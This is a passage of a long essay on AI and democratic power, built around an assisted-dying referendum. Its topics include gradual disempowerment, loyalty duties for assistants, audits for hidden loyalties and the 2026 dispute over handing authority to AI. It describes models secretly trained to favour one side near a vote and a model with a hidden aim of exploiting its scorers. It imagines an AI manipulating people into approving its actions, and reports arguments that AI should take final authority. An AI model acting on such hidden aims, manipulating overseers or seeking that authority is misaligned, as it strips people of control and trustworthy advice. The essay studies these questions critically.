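An expiry date or a deal between the campaigns works only if somebody enforces it, and the proposal to keep humans in charge doesn't specify which humans. Christiano's assistant obeys its user. If everybody has an equally good assistant, people's relative power stays about the same, but if the health minister's AI systems are far better than anyone else's, their obedience makes her far more powerful.

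### Orders that nobody refuses

Suppose the country votes against assisted dying and the minister starts a program anyway. Today she would need lawyers, pharmacists, inspectors and accountants to cooperate. If she needs fifty people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or calling a journalist, the chance that nobody does either is about 8 percent. If AI systems do the work and only three people instruct them, that chance rises to 86 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently. In practice, one official's refusal encourages others, but when an order passes through fewer people, there are still fewer who might object.

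Dean Ball, who works on an OpenAI team that studies concentration of power, applies this reasoning to whole states. Rulers have always needed willing soldiers, police and clerks, and workers willing to pay taxes. Writing in a personal capacity in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that machines may replace the soldiers, police and clerks, and that revenue from data centers may replace the workers' taxes. People could then lose their power while still voting as usual. He uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper, and shares Madison's remedy of setting powerful actors against one another. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because malicious individuals could then easily harm thousands of people.

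An AI could also refuse, as the reluctant official does. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on protesters. But someone has to decide in advance which orders are illegitimate, and the minister could use a model without that rule.

### States and companies that no longer need people

People could also lose influence without anyone trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and labor's share of national output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A government that needs skilled workers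 has a reason to run good schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights.

Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, give some idea of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly.

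They describe a loop through the economy, the state and culture that can run even if every AI system does exactly what its company or ministry asks. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors are doing so. It spends some of the extra profit on lobbying for rules that let it automate more, and on persuading the public that this is progress. As wages shrink, the government gets less of its revenue from workers and loses less by ignoring them. It also automates its own offices and police, which makes protest less effective. Workers then have less power to resist the next round of automation.

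A remedy in one part of the loop can create a problem in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on it for their living, which gives it leverage over them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence people still have, for instance by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how complicated laws have become. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue, and develop AI delegates to represent people's interests. They consider limits on AI mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

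The incentives could also affect the assisted dying law itself. A ministry that pays for long-term care and no longer needs taxes from patients or their families would have a financial reason to prefer a yes vote.

### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People who own capital would still receive income after wages disappeared, and their AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. People would still have most of the money, so they would largely decide which cultural products sell.

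In the notes, the critic also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control, since truthful AI advisers would let them foresee it and they are few enough to coordinate. The critic guesses that if people solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This criticism is reasonable, but it won't reassure the voter who nursed her father, because she loses her say whether power goes to machines or to a few dozen people.

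Defenders of the paper reply that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say over it. A ministry's AI systems might likewise serve the ministry as an institution while the minister signs whatever they draft. Skeptics answer that English kings noticed they were losing power, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed. The history is therefore evidence against the idea that rulers would lose power without noticing. It also suggests that subjects won concessions partly because they could fight, and automated armies and police would weaken that threat.

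The critic would deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, with much better AI to help. Waiting makes sense if the people who notice the problem can still act on it, but in the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, those people are losing the leverage that votes, wages and strikes give them.

### Income and property that survive the loss of work

In Christiano's scheme, Alice can spend years deliberating because her AI looks after her fortune. If she starts with nothing, the AI has nothing to invest. If she also depends on a payment that the government can stop at will, she takes a risk whenever she opposes the government, including in a referendum.

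Existing property law and welfare systems provide part of what the proposal needs. Alaska has gone further, paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to pay it in full, but the legislature has often approved less.

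Alaskans could at least put pressure on their politicians, who still needed their votes. A share of AI companies that people owned outright would be harder to take away than a yearly grant, but courts and police would still have to protect it. That protection matters more once nobody wants people's labor, because anyone who loses their savings can't go back to work as they could today.

### Access to good assistants

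If only the campaigns and the ministry had good assistants, voters couldn't check their claims or negotiate with them on equal terms. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* commits the company to distributing the benefits of AI as widely as possible, and rejects a future in which a few companies, governments or individuals hold the power. Altman (2026) warns in *Our principles* that a small group could come to hold that power. But these are the company's own promises, and it also decides who gets its best models and at what price.

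Many people can already use a chatbot for free, though paying customers usually get better models or higher usage limits. Some governments pay for access. Estonia, for example, began a program in 2025 to give about 20,000 secondary school students AI tools for learning. A government could pay for an assistant for every voter, but if it chose a single supplier, any slant in that product would reach the whole electorate. Vouchers that people could spend on competing assistants would reduce this risk.

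Equal access may matter less for persuasion than for other tasks. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra computing power made models only slightly more persuasive, so a campaign doesn't need the most expensive model to influence a voter. And if, as Dai argues, manipulating people is easier than protecting them, giving the voter the same model won't make her safe. Owning the best model would probably be a bigger advantage in drafting contracts, finding loopholes or planning a long legal fight.

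### A duty of loyalty to the user

If a chain of private hospices paid the company behind the voter's assistant for referrals, the assistant could mention hospice care a little more often without telling her anything false. A lawyer who took money from the other side would break the law, because lawyers owe their clients loyalty.

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data, and called such companies "information fiduciaries." Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when users stay online longer or reveal more. Members of the US Congress have introduced the Data Care Act several times since 2018, but it has not passed. It would create duties of care and loyalty for online services. American federal law still places no general duty of loyalty on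 the makers of AI assistants.

The European Union's AI Act forbids some disloyal behavior by AI systems. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

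Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It isn't clear that leading someone to vote yes would count as significant harm. The first ban also wouldn't cover most accidental steering, like that of the AI facilitators in the charity experiment.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote, including in referendums. This covers a campaign's persuasion chatbot, but probably not an ordinary assistant that millions of voters happen to consult. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

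An assistant's loyalty to its user also needs limits. The campaign manager has an assistant too, and a perfectly loyal one would help him mislead voters. Lawyers must serve their clients but may not lie to a court, and an assistant would need comparable duties to the people its user is trying to influence.

### Testing for hidden loyalties

A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a company has broken it. A developer, a rogue employee or a foreign government could train an assistant to favor one side, but only under certain conditions, such as during the last week before a vote. Testers who compare paired speeches to look for political bias would miss this bias if they ran the test a month earlier.

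Auditors may need to see inside the model to find such a loyalty. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. Most journalists, academics and election officials also have only outside access.

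In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to make audits of advanced AI both mandatory and independent. Voluntary transparency, they wrote, goes only as far as the companies allow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also compare three bills before Congress, none of which has become law:

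| Bill | Who would test models | Government's power | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Independent verification organizations | Approve each advanced model before release | Relies on others to do the testing |
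| FRONTIER Act (House, revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling." In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid having different rules in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the bill has since changed.

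Who tests models for hidden loyalties matters, because a private auditor may go easy on a company that pays it, and a government auditor may overlook a slant that helps the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. But a rule that models must pass a test will be weak if the agency can't keep up with new releases.

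The bills mainly address dangerous models. A test for help with weapons or cyberattacks would probably not catch an assistant that moved one voter in a hundred towards yes. Inspectors who already had access to a model could also look for political loyalties, if lawmakers told them to.

Developers are also trying to influence the law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. A legislator's staff could easily have asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to compare the two bills, which is one reason for outsiders to test how assistants discuss their makers.

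### Agreements between people whose AI systems obey only them

Suppose the two campaigns agree to switch off their AI persuaders for the last week before the vote. Each campaign manager's AI obeys him, so either manager could agree and then order his AI to break the agreement. In the comments on *Corrigibility*, a reader asked Christiano about this problem. AI systems might be good at cooperating because they can be more transparent than people, but an AI can't rely on another AI's promise if that AI's user can overrule it.

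Christiano replied that the two sides could use a "treaty AI" to enforce their agreement. Each campaign might leave a deposit with it, which would go to the other side if that campaign broke the agreement. If breaking the agreement is worth £2 million to a campaign and the treaty AI detects 80 percent of breaches, each deposit must be larger than £2.5 million to deter a breach, because 80 percent of £2.5 million is £2 million. A campaign that cares only about winning might still decide that victory is worth more than any deposit it can afford.

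The treaty AI has to ignore orders from both managers, so neither can correct it if it makes a mistake. Christiano finds this "a bit scary," and often imagines the treaty AI being corrigible to a judiciary instead. The judges wouldn't need to be fast or cheap enough to enforce the agreement themselves. The treaty AI could freeze a deposit within seconds of an apparent breach, and the judges could then take a month to decide whether the freeze was justified.

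Christiano acknowledges that this leaves open how to build the judiciary. The judges would probably use AI assistants, so the assistants' loyalty would matter to both campaigns. If the government were a party to the agreement, the judges would also need officials or AI systems that would obey them even when the government objected.

He separates the problem of making binding agreements from the problem of delegating to an AI. If people can bind themselves by any method, they can tell their obedient AI systems to carry out what they agreed. Courts already bind people, since a manager who faces prison for ignoring a court order has a strong reason to tell his AI to comply. A parliament could give an electoral commission similar powers over campaigns.

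Existing courts are slow. A court overturned the 2014 mayoral election in the London borough of Tower Hamlets eleven months after the vote. If a ruling took that long, a campaign could break the agreement, win the referendum and see the law take effect before any judge ruled. A treaty AI answerable to the court would help, but no country seems to use one for elections.

### Who writes the assistants' rules

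Somebody also has to decide what a loyal, unbiased assistant may do. At present, developers mostly decide this, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare two alternatives, letting experts in ethics choose the rules or letting the people the AI affects choose them.

The argument starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a single right answer. A developer therefore can't justify imposing rules by pointing to proof that they are correct. Democratic procedures try to justify rules in another way, by giving people a say in them.

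People may also choose better than experts, because they know their own interests and experts have biases. Some advocates of democracy appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 assembly members judge independently and each has a 55 percent chance of choosing the better rule, the majority will choose it about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 members, the figure rises to 99.9 percent. But if each member has only a 45 percent chance, the larger group is almost certain to choose the worse rule.

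Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and that the same mathematics could apply to a large panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach. If all 1,001 people follow the same AI assistant's advice, their votes together provide no more evidence than the assistant's single answer.

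The objection that experts would impose their values doesn't depend on who chooses better. Steingrüber and Baum think its most promising version is that rules built into an AI might coerce its users. For this objection to succeed, the rules must coerce people, the coercion must be illegitimate, and a democratic procedure must be able to remedy it when an expert one can't. If a voter can easily switch to an assistant with different rules, it is hard to call the rules coercive. The objection is much stronger if every school, hospital and ministry uses the same model. Even a vote wouldn't fully answer the objection, since the losing minority must still live with the majority's rules.

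They lean towards a mixture of the two, with safeguards against monopoly. For example, the public might say which considerations matter, while experts add ones the public missed or veto some. For questions about assisted dying, the public could decide whether assistants should volunteer their own opinions, and doctors could check what the assistants say about pain relief.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a small trial of public rule-writing in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules, which shared about half their ideas with the company's own. But Anthropic organized the exercise and remained free to ignore the results. The public would have real authority only if the company had to adopt the public's rules or give public reasons for refusing.

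### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama said it would take charge of public procurement and make tenders free of corruption.

Diella was a minister in name only. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, and the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The government's information technology agency had built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. Control therefore lay with Rama, the people who wrote the criteria for tenders, and the engineers who could change the system. When Rama introduced Diella, the government didn't explain how people would oversee the system or prevent tampering.

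That December, Albanian prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations don't show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they illustrate why replacing an official with software doesn't remove the people who could be corrupt.

Rama also announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. They would follow debates and suggest whom to counterattack. If only the governing party had such help, the opposition would be at the same disadvantage as a voter without a good assistant.

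Conversely, a person can appear to be in charge while signing decisions that an AI has in effect made. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes three ways groups of people can lose control. AI can replace people in a decision, gain something like a vote of its own, or choose which options people see. Boudreaux considers the third, which he calls agenda control, the most subtle, because people never learn what the AI left out. An official who chose among three bids that Diella had selected from forty would formally be in charge but would know nothing about the other 37.

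The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent ineffective oversight. People who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. These rules wouldn't cover Diella, since Albania isn't an EU member and procurement isn't on the Act's high-risk list. They also let the organization using the system choose its supervisors. If a campaign used a chatbot to persuade people, the supervisors would be campaign staff, who want the chatbot to succeed.

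Boudreaux and a colleague at RAND are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. The audits would look at trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A low override rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. A health ministry, for example, could find out which by occasionally inserting a recommendation with a known error and recording whether an official catches it.

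## When people should rely on an AI's judgment instead of their own

An official who has checked an AI's recommendations for a year and found only one mistake may wonder why she still spends half her day checking them. Christiano's rule is that people should delegate a decision only when they trust an AI's judgment more than their own. This would eventually allow a lot of delegation, at different times for different decisions. But people can come to trust an AI because it is usually right or because it is persuasive, and they may not be able to tell which.

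### Endorsement

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski asks what could give people a good reason to say "if the AI says so, then I trust it." He begins with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that, on learning it, she would adopt it. For a claim X and any probability p:

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p

In words, Alice's probability for X, given that Bob's is p, is also p. Suppose the voter who nursed her father thinks there is a 50 percent chance that doctors usually predict correctly whether a patient will die within six months. She endorses her assistant on this claim if she would adopt whatever probability it gave, so that she would move to 80 percent if it said 80 percent. If she would move only to 65 percent when it said 80 percent, she treats its opinion as evidence but doesn't endorse it.

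Alice can endorse Bob's opinions on everything or on a single question. The voter might endorse her assistant's opinions about pain relief but not its opinion of the bill. Demski extends endorsement to decisions, where Alice would copy Bob's best guess about what to do.

Christiano's rule requires less than this. Suppose a question has a right answer, the AI gets such questions right 80 percent of the time and the voter 60 percent, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, she should trust the AI's judgment over her own, but the chance that it is right is only 73 percent, because her disagreement is also evidence. If instead four people as reliable as she is had independently reached the opposite answer, the chance would be 44 percent. So someone deciding alone should follow the AI, but an assembly might do better to outvote it if its members haven't all used the same assistant.

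The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person endorses her own future opinions. Demski finds this unrealistic for people, because they forget things and are sometimes drunk or exhausted. He wouldn't defer to his future self of a year from now about what he ate for lunch yesterday. The voter can reasonably trust the opinion she will hold after a month of reading, but not the one she will hold after a sleepless night.

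### Legitimate reasoning

A developer could train an AI to predict what people would endorse, then have it search for the answer with the highest score. Demski expects that answer to exploit some flaw in how people decide what to believe, which is close to Dai's worry about searching for whatever a person finds most convincing. A partial remedy is to "quantilize," or choose at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 explanations of the bill, and the highest-scoring one is a trick. If the AI picks at random from the top 100 instead of always showing the top one, it shows the trick one time in a hundred, though its explanation is usually slightly less convincing.

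Demski wants an AI to aim for legitimacy, his word for reasoning that people ought to endorse, whether or not they currently do. He lists dozens of signs of legitimacy, including that an argument is valid, has credible assumptions, survives attempts to disprove it, and wasn't shaped to reach a chosen conclusion. Another is that no equally good argument supports the opposite. Some signs come from politics and law, such as a fair trial or a chance for the people affected to object.

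An obedient AI could still be dangerous if it ignored whether people's feedback was legitimate. Demski imagines an AI that fully endorses its own future opinions while people keep retraining it. If it predicts on Tuesday that people will say on Wednesday that it should already have shut down, it shuts down on Tuesday, so people can in effect correct it before they notice the problem. But it could also manipulate them into approving of what it did, because it would count their approval as correct however it came about. Demski therefore wants the AI to trust later feedback only if people arrive at it legitimately.

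How people would reach an opinion also matters when an AI assistant predicts what the public will think. An assistant might forecast that most citizens will support assisted dying in ten years, and offer this as a reason to vote yes now. The forecast gives voters some reason to do so if citizens would come to that view by living with the law and arguing about it, but none if they would come to it through ten years of slanted answers from the assistant.

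Demski has no definition of manipulation, and he suspects that legitimacy is too complicated for any simple theory. People and AI systems would have to improve their understanding of legitimacy together, so he needs something like Christiano's basin argument, in which an approximately right system helps to correct itself. He concedes that an AI that avoided many ways of manipulating people but missed a few could still cause a catastrophe. He also concedes that the argument needs a measure of closeness under which near misses are safe, which he doesn't have yet.

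One reader objected that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead to incompatible results. An assembly member who accepts her church's teaching as a source of moral knowledge would train an AI differently from a member who thinks that teaching proves nothing. The reader advised continuing to make choices that seem legitimate locally, without demanding a guarantee about where they lead.

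### Why being convinced may be weak evidence

Suppose the voter's assistant argues for a yes vote and convinces her. By Bayes' rule, she should then multiply her earlier odds that it is right by the chance that she would be convinced if it were right, divided by the chance that she would be convinced if it were wrong.

If a person has a 90 percent chance of being convinced by an AI assistant when it is right and a 30 percent chance when it is wrong, then being convinced triples the odds that it is right. Someone who started at even odds is now at three to one, or 75 percent. If both chances are 95 percent, the odds don't change, because she was just as likely to be convinced if the assistant was wrong.

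| Chance of convincing her if right | Chance of convincing her if wrong | Odds if she is convinced | Odds if she is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Multiply by 3 | Divide by 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | Multiply by 1.1 | Divide by 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | No change | No change |

When an AI adviser can nearly always convince people of the truth and can usually convince them of falsehoods too, a voter learns little from being convinced. But if the adviser fails to convince her, she has good reason to doubt its claim, because it rarely fails when the claim is true.

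Current models are well short of 0.95 on political questions. In the persuasion experiments, even the best models persuaded fewer than half of the people who initially disagreed. But the models were arguing for positions that researchers had assigned to them, so their success had little to do with whether those positions were right.

Organizers could estimate how often people accept true and false answers from the assistant by having it argue for the true answer on half of a set of factual questions and for a false one on the rest. The assistant's record is also evidence, separate from its arguments. If it has been right nine times out of ten on similar questions, the odds that it is right start at nine to one, even if its explanation is dull. The voter should therefore give more weight to the record than to the feeling of being convinced.

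### Questions with answers people can check

For some questions, people don't need to trust the AI. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so it makes no difference who wrote it or how persuasive they are. Forecasts take longer to check. If an AI gives each of a thousand patients a 70 percent chance of dying within six months, about 700 of them will die in that time if its forecasts are well calibrated. A hospital can compare the AI's record with its doctors'.

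Nothing that happens after a referendum on assisted dying will show in the same way that the country voted correctly. If 2,000 people a year choose an assisted death, supporters may see 2,000 people spared a bad death and opponents may see evidence of pressure, even if both sides accept every figure in the annual report.

Much of the disagreement still depends on facts, and the voter could defer to an assistant on those while deciding the moral question herself. She would need to tell the two apart. An assistant might have an excellent record of predicting whether patients will die within six months, but that record alone would not justify trusting it on whether six months is the right limit, which is a moral question.

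In June the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argued in Forethought's newsletter that people should hand important decisions to AI systems that are good at philosophical reflection. He argues that such systems would be more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. The argument has some force, since whole societies defended slavery for centuries. But it depends on recognizing which AI systems are good at this kind of reflection. METR recently found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to doubt that present systems are.

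### Deferring to someone else's moral judgment

Philosophers disagreed about moral deference long before chatbots existed. Moral deference means accepting another person's moral judgment because she is reliable, without grasping her reasons. In 2009 Alison Hills described Eleanor, who enjoys meat but accepts from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, which is the ability to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases.

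A voter who said yes only because her assistant recommended it would soon notice that she had no reasons of her own. If parliament proposed extending the law to people with incurable illnesses who might live for another twenty years, she would have to ask the assistant again. And she could tell a neighbor who voted no only that an assistant she trusts recommended voting yes.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014. He considers a citizen who tends to support his country's wars and later regret it, and whose friend tends to judge them correctly from the start. Enoch thinks the citizen should defer to his friend about the next war, because relying on his own judgment carries a greater risk of supporting something terrible, and other people will bear the consequences.

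This is a strong argument in a referendum, because strangers will live and die under the law. Understanding the reasons is good for the voter, but a patient could fairly object to bearing a greater risk of a bad law so that the voter can understand them.

The argument assumes that people can identify the more reliable judge. Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no such independent check on a moral expert. Enoch's citizen can use his own later regrets as a partial check, but this becomes unreliable when his adviser is a persuasive AI, because the AI can influence what he regrets.

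An assembly could test an AI's moral judgment without letting the AI influence its members. The organizers would ask the AI for verdicts on ten moral questions and seal the answers. The members would deliberate on the same questions for a month without AI, then compare their verdicts with the sealed ones. If the verdicts matched, the AI could predict what these people conclude after careful thought, which might justify using it to prepare an agenda or settle minor points. The test provides less evidence about cases where the AI and the members would still disagree after a month, and deferring to the AI would change the outcome only in those cases.

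Enoch's conclusion therefore depends on a condition that nobody can yet show any AI meets on a question like assisted dying. Until someone can, the voter has good reason to treat her assistant's moral verdict like a wise friend's disagreement, as a reason to reconsider the question.

### The dispute over handover in late 2026

Delegating one decision to an AI is very different from handover, which means giving AI systems final authority over decisions people now make. In autumn 2026, the leaders of several AI companies began to argue publicly about handover.

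In an October lecture, OpenAI executive Dean Ball said the industry had largely accepted that machines would take over the running of companies and governments (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball, who despises this consensus, said it exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they agree it is good. He later published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as his personal view, titled *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

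Ruxandra Teslo wrote *Handing over humanity* (2026) three weeks after moving to San Francisco, where she found the idea of handing control to AI common. A man building AI at a large company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option. She also quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has publicly defended a version of handover. He says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity."

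Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on November 25, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge," even if people make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

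Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had already opposed a handover to AI, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November.

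Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposes the first and thinks the second will often save lives. He also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story.

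Commentators disagree about whether to believe Dario Amodei's disavowal of AI handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public.

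Mowshowitz writes that every alternative to handover he has heard is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He says most company leaders know that people don't want handover but have nothing better to offer.

### Where a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction works well for his own examples. A self-driving car still goes where the passenger wants, under traffic laws that people wrote. Other cases are harder to place. Suppose a country votes to allow assisted dying for people who have a terminal illness and a "settled wish" to die, and the health ministry has an AI decide applications. Each application is a task with a beginning and an end. But after 5,000 decisions, whatever the AI counts as a settled wish has become the law in practice, and no voter or legislator chose it.

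One of Amodei's own ideas crosses the line he draws. Mills notes that in a 2024 essay, Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He presented this as one possibility and added that those judgments could be based on human values. But the AI systems would still be deciding who gets what, which is a large part of what governments do.

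Whether people set the standard and can see how the AI applies it is a better test than the length of the task. The ministry could publish a sample of the AI's decisions every month, and parliament could amend the definition if it disliked the decisions. Without oversight of this kind, people who delegate a long enough series of tasks end up handing control to the AI.

### Lives saved by better decisions

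Supporters of wider delegation often start with the example of self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show that cars drive more safely without people, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths, and that the same will be true of medicine and disaster prevention.

Refusing to rely on an AI's judgment can do great harm, and a principle of human control that ignored this harm would be hard to defend. Suppose doctors misjudge whether a patient is terminally ill in 10 percent of applications and an AI does so in 4 percent. With 1,000 applications a year, relying on the doctors instead of the AI would mean 60 more errors a year, some of them fatal.

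The argument for relying on an AI's judgment requires a measure of better outcomes that everyone accepts. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, but people disagree about whether an assisted death at a patient's request is a harm or a mercy, so no count of lives can show which assisted dying law is better. The argument supports relying on the AI to forecast a law's effects and leaving voters to decide whether to pass it.

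It also assumes that the AI will behave well. A car's safety record comes from millions of ordinary journeys, so it provides little evidence of what a far more powerful system would do once nobody could overrule it. Alexander's condition is that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned, but Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could.

### Whether people could stay in control

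The argument for handover that seems to worry its opponents most is that human control won't last. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle," but that organizations keep handing more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goals, because those that do succeed. A ministry, company or army that waits for a human signature will lose to one that doesn't.

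Ball replied, according to The Harvard Crimson, that believers have overestimated the speed of the change. Someone who held this view five or ten years ago and heard what AI can do now would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about forecasts, but it concerns systems that still need people for a lot. Ball admits he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people, many of liberalism's basic principles may have to "go out the window."

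Some opponents do have a plan. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using AI to monitor AI, so that aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's essay but notes that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people also lacks a way to set or enforce the limits.

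The charge that opponents of handing control to AI have no stable alternative is largely correct for now. But the difficulty of keeping control doesn't make it right to give it away, and Mowshowitz himself concludes that companies should not build superintelligent AI. People also don't have to keep control forever. If they had a 5 percent chance of losing it each year, they would have about a 60 percent chance of still holding it after ten years and an 8 percent chance after fifty. Those odds are bad for a permanent arrangement. They are better, though still alarming, for a ten-year period of deliberation, and they give people a strong reason to spend part of that time lowering the annual risk.

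Believing that loss of control is inevitable can also make it more likely, because people who expect to lose control have less reason to invest in keeping it. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo's observation that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

### Legitimacy and self-determination

Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. A dictator might decide faster, and even better, without having any right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund puts the objection to rule by experts this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By this standard, an AI's reasoning could be flawless, and legitimate in Demski's sense, without giving the AI any authority over the people it reasoned about.

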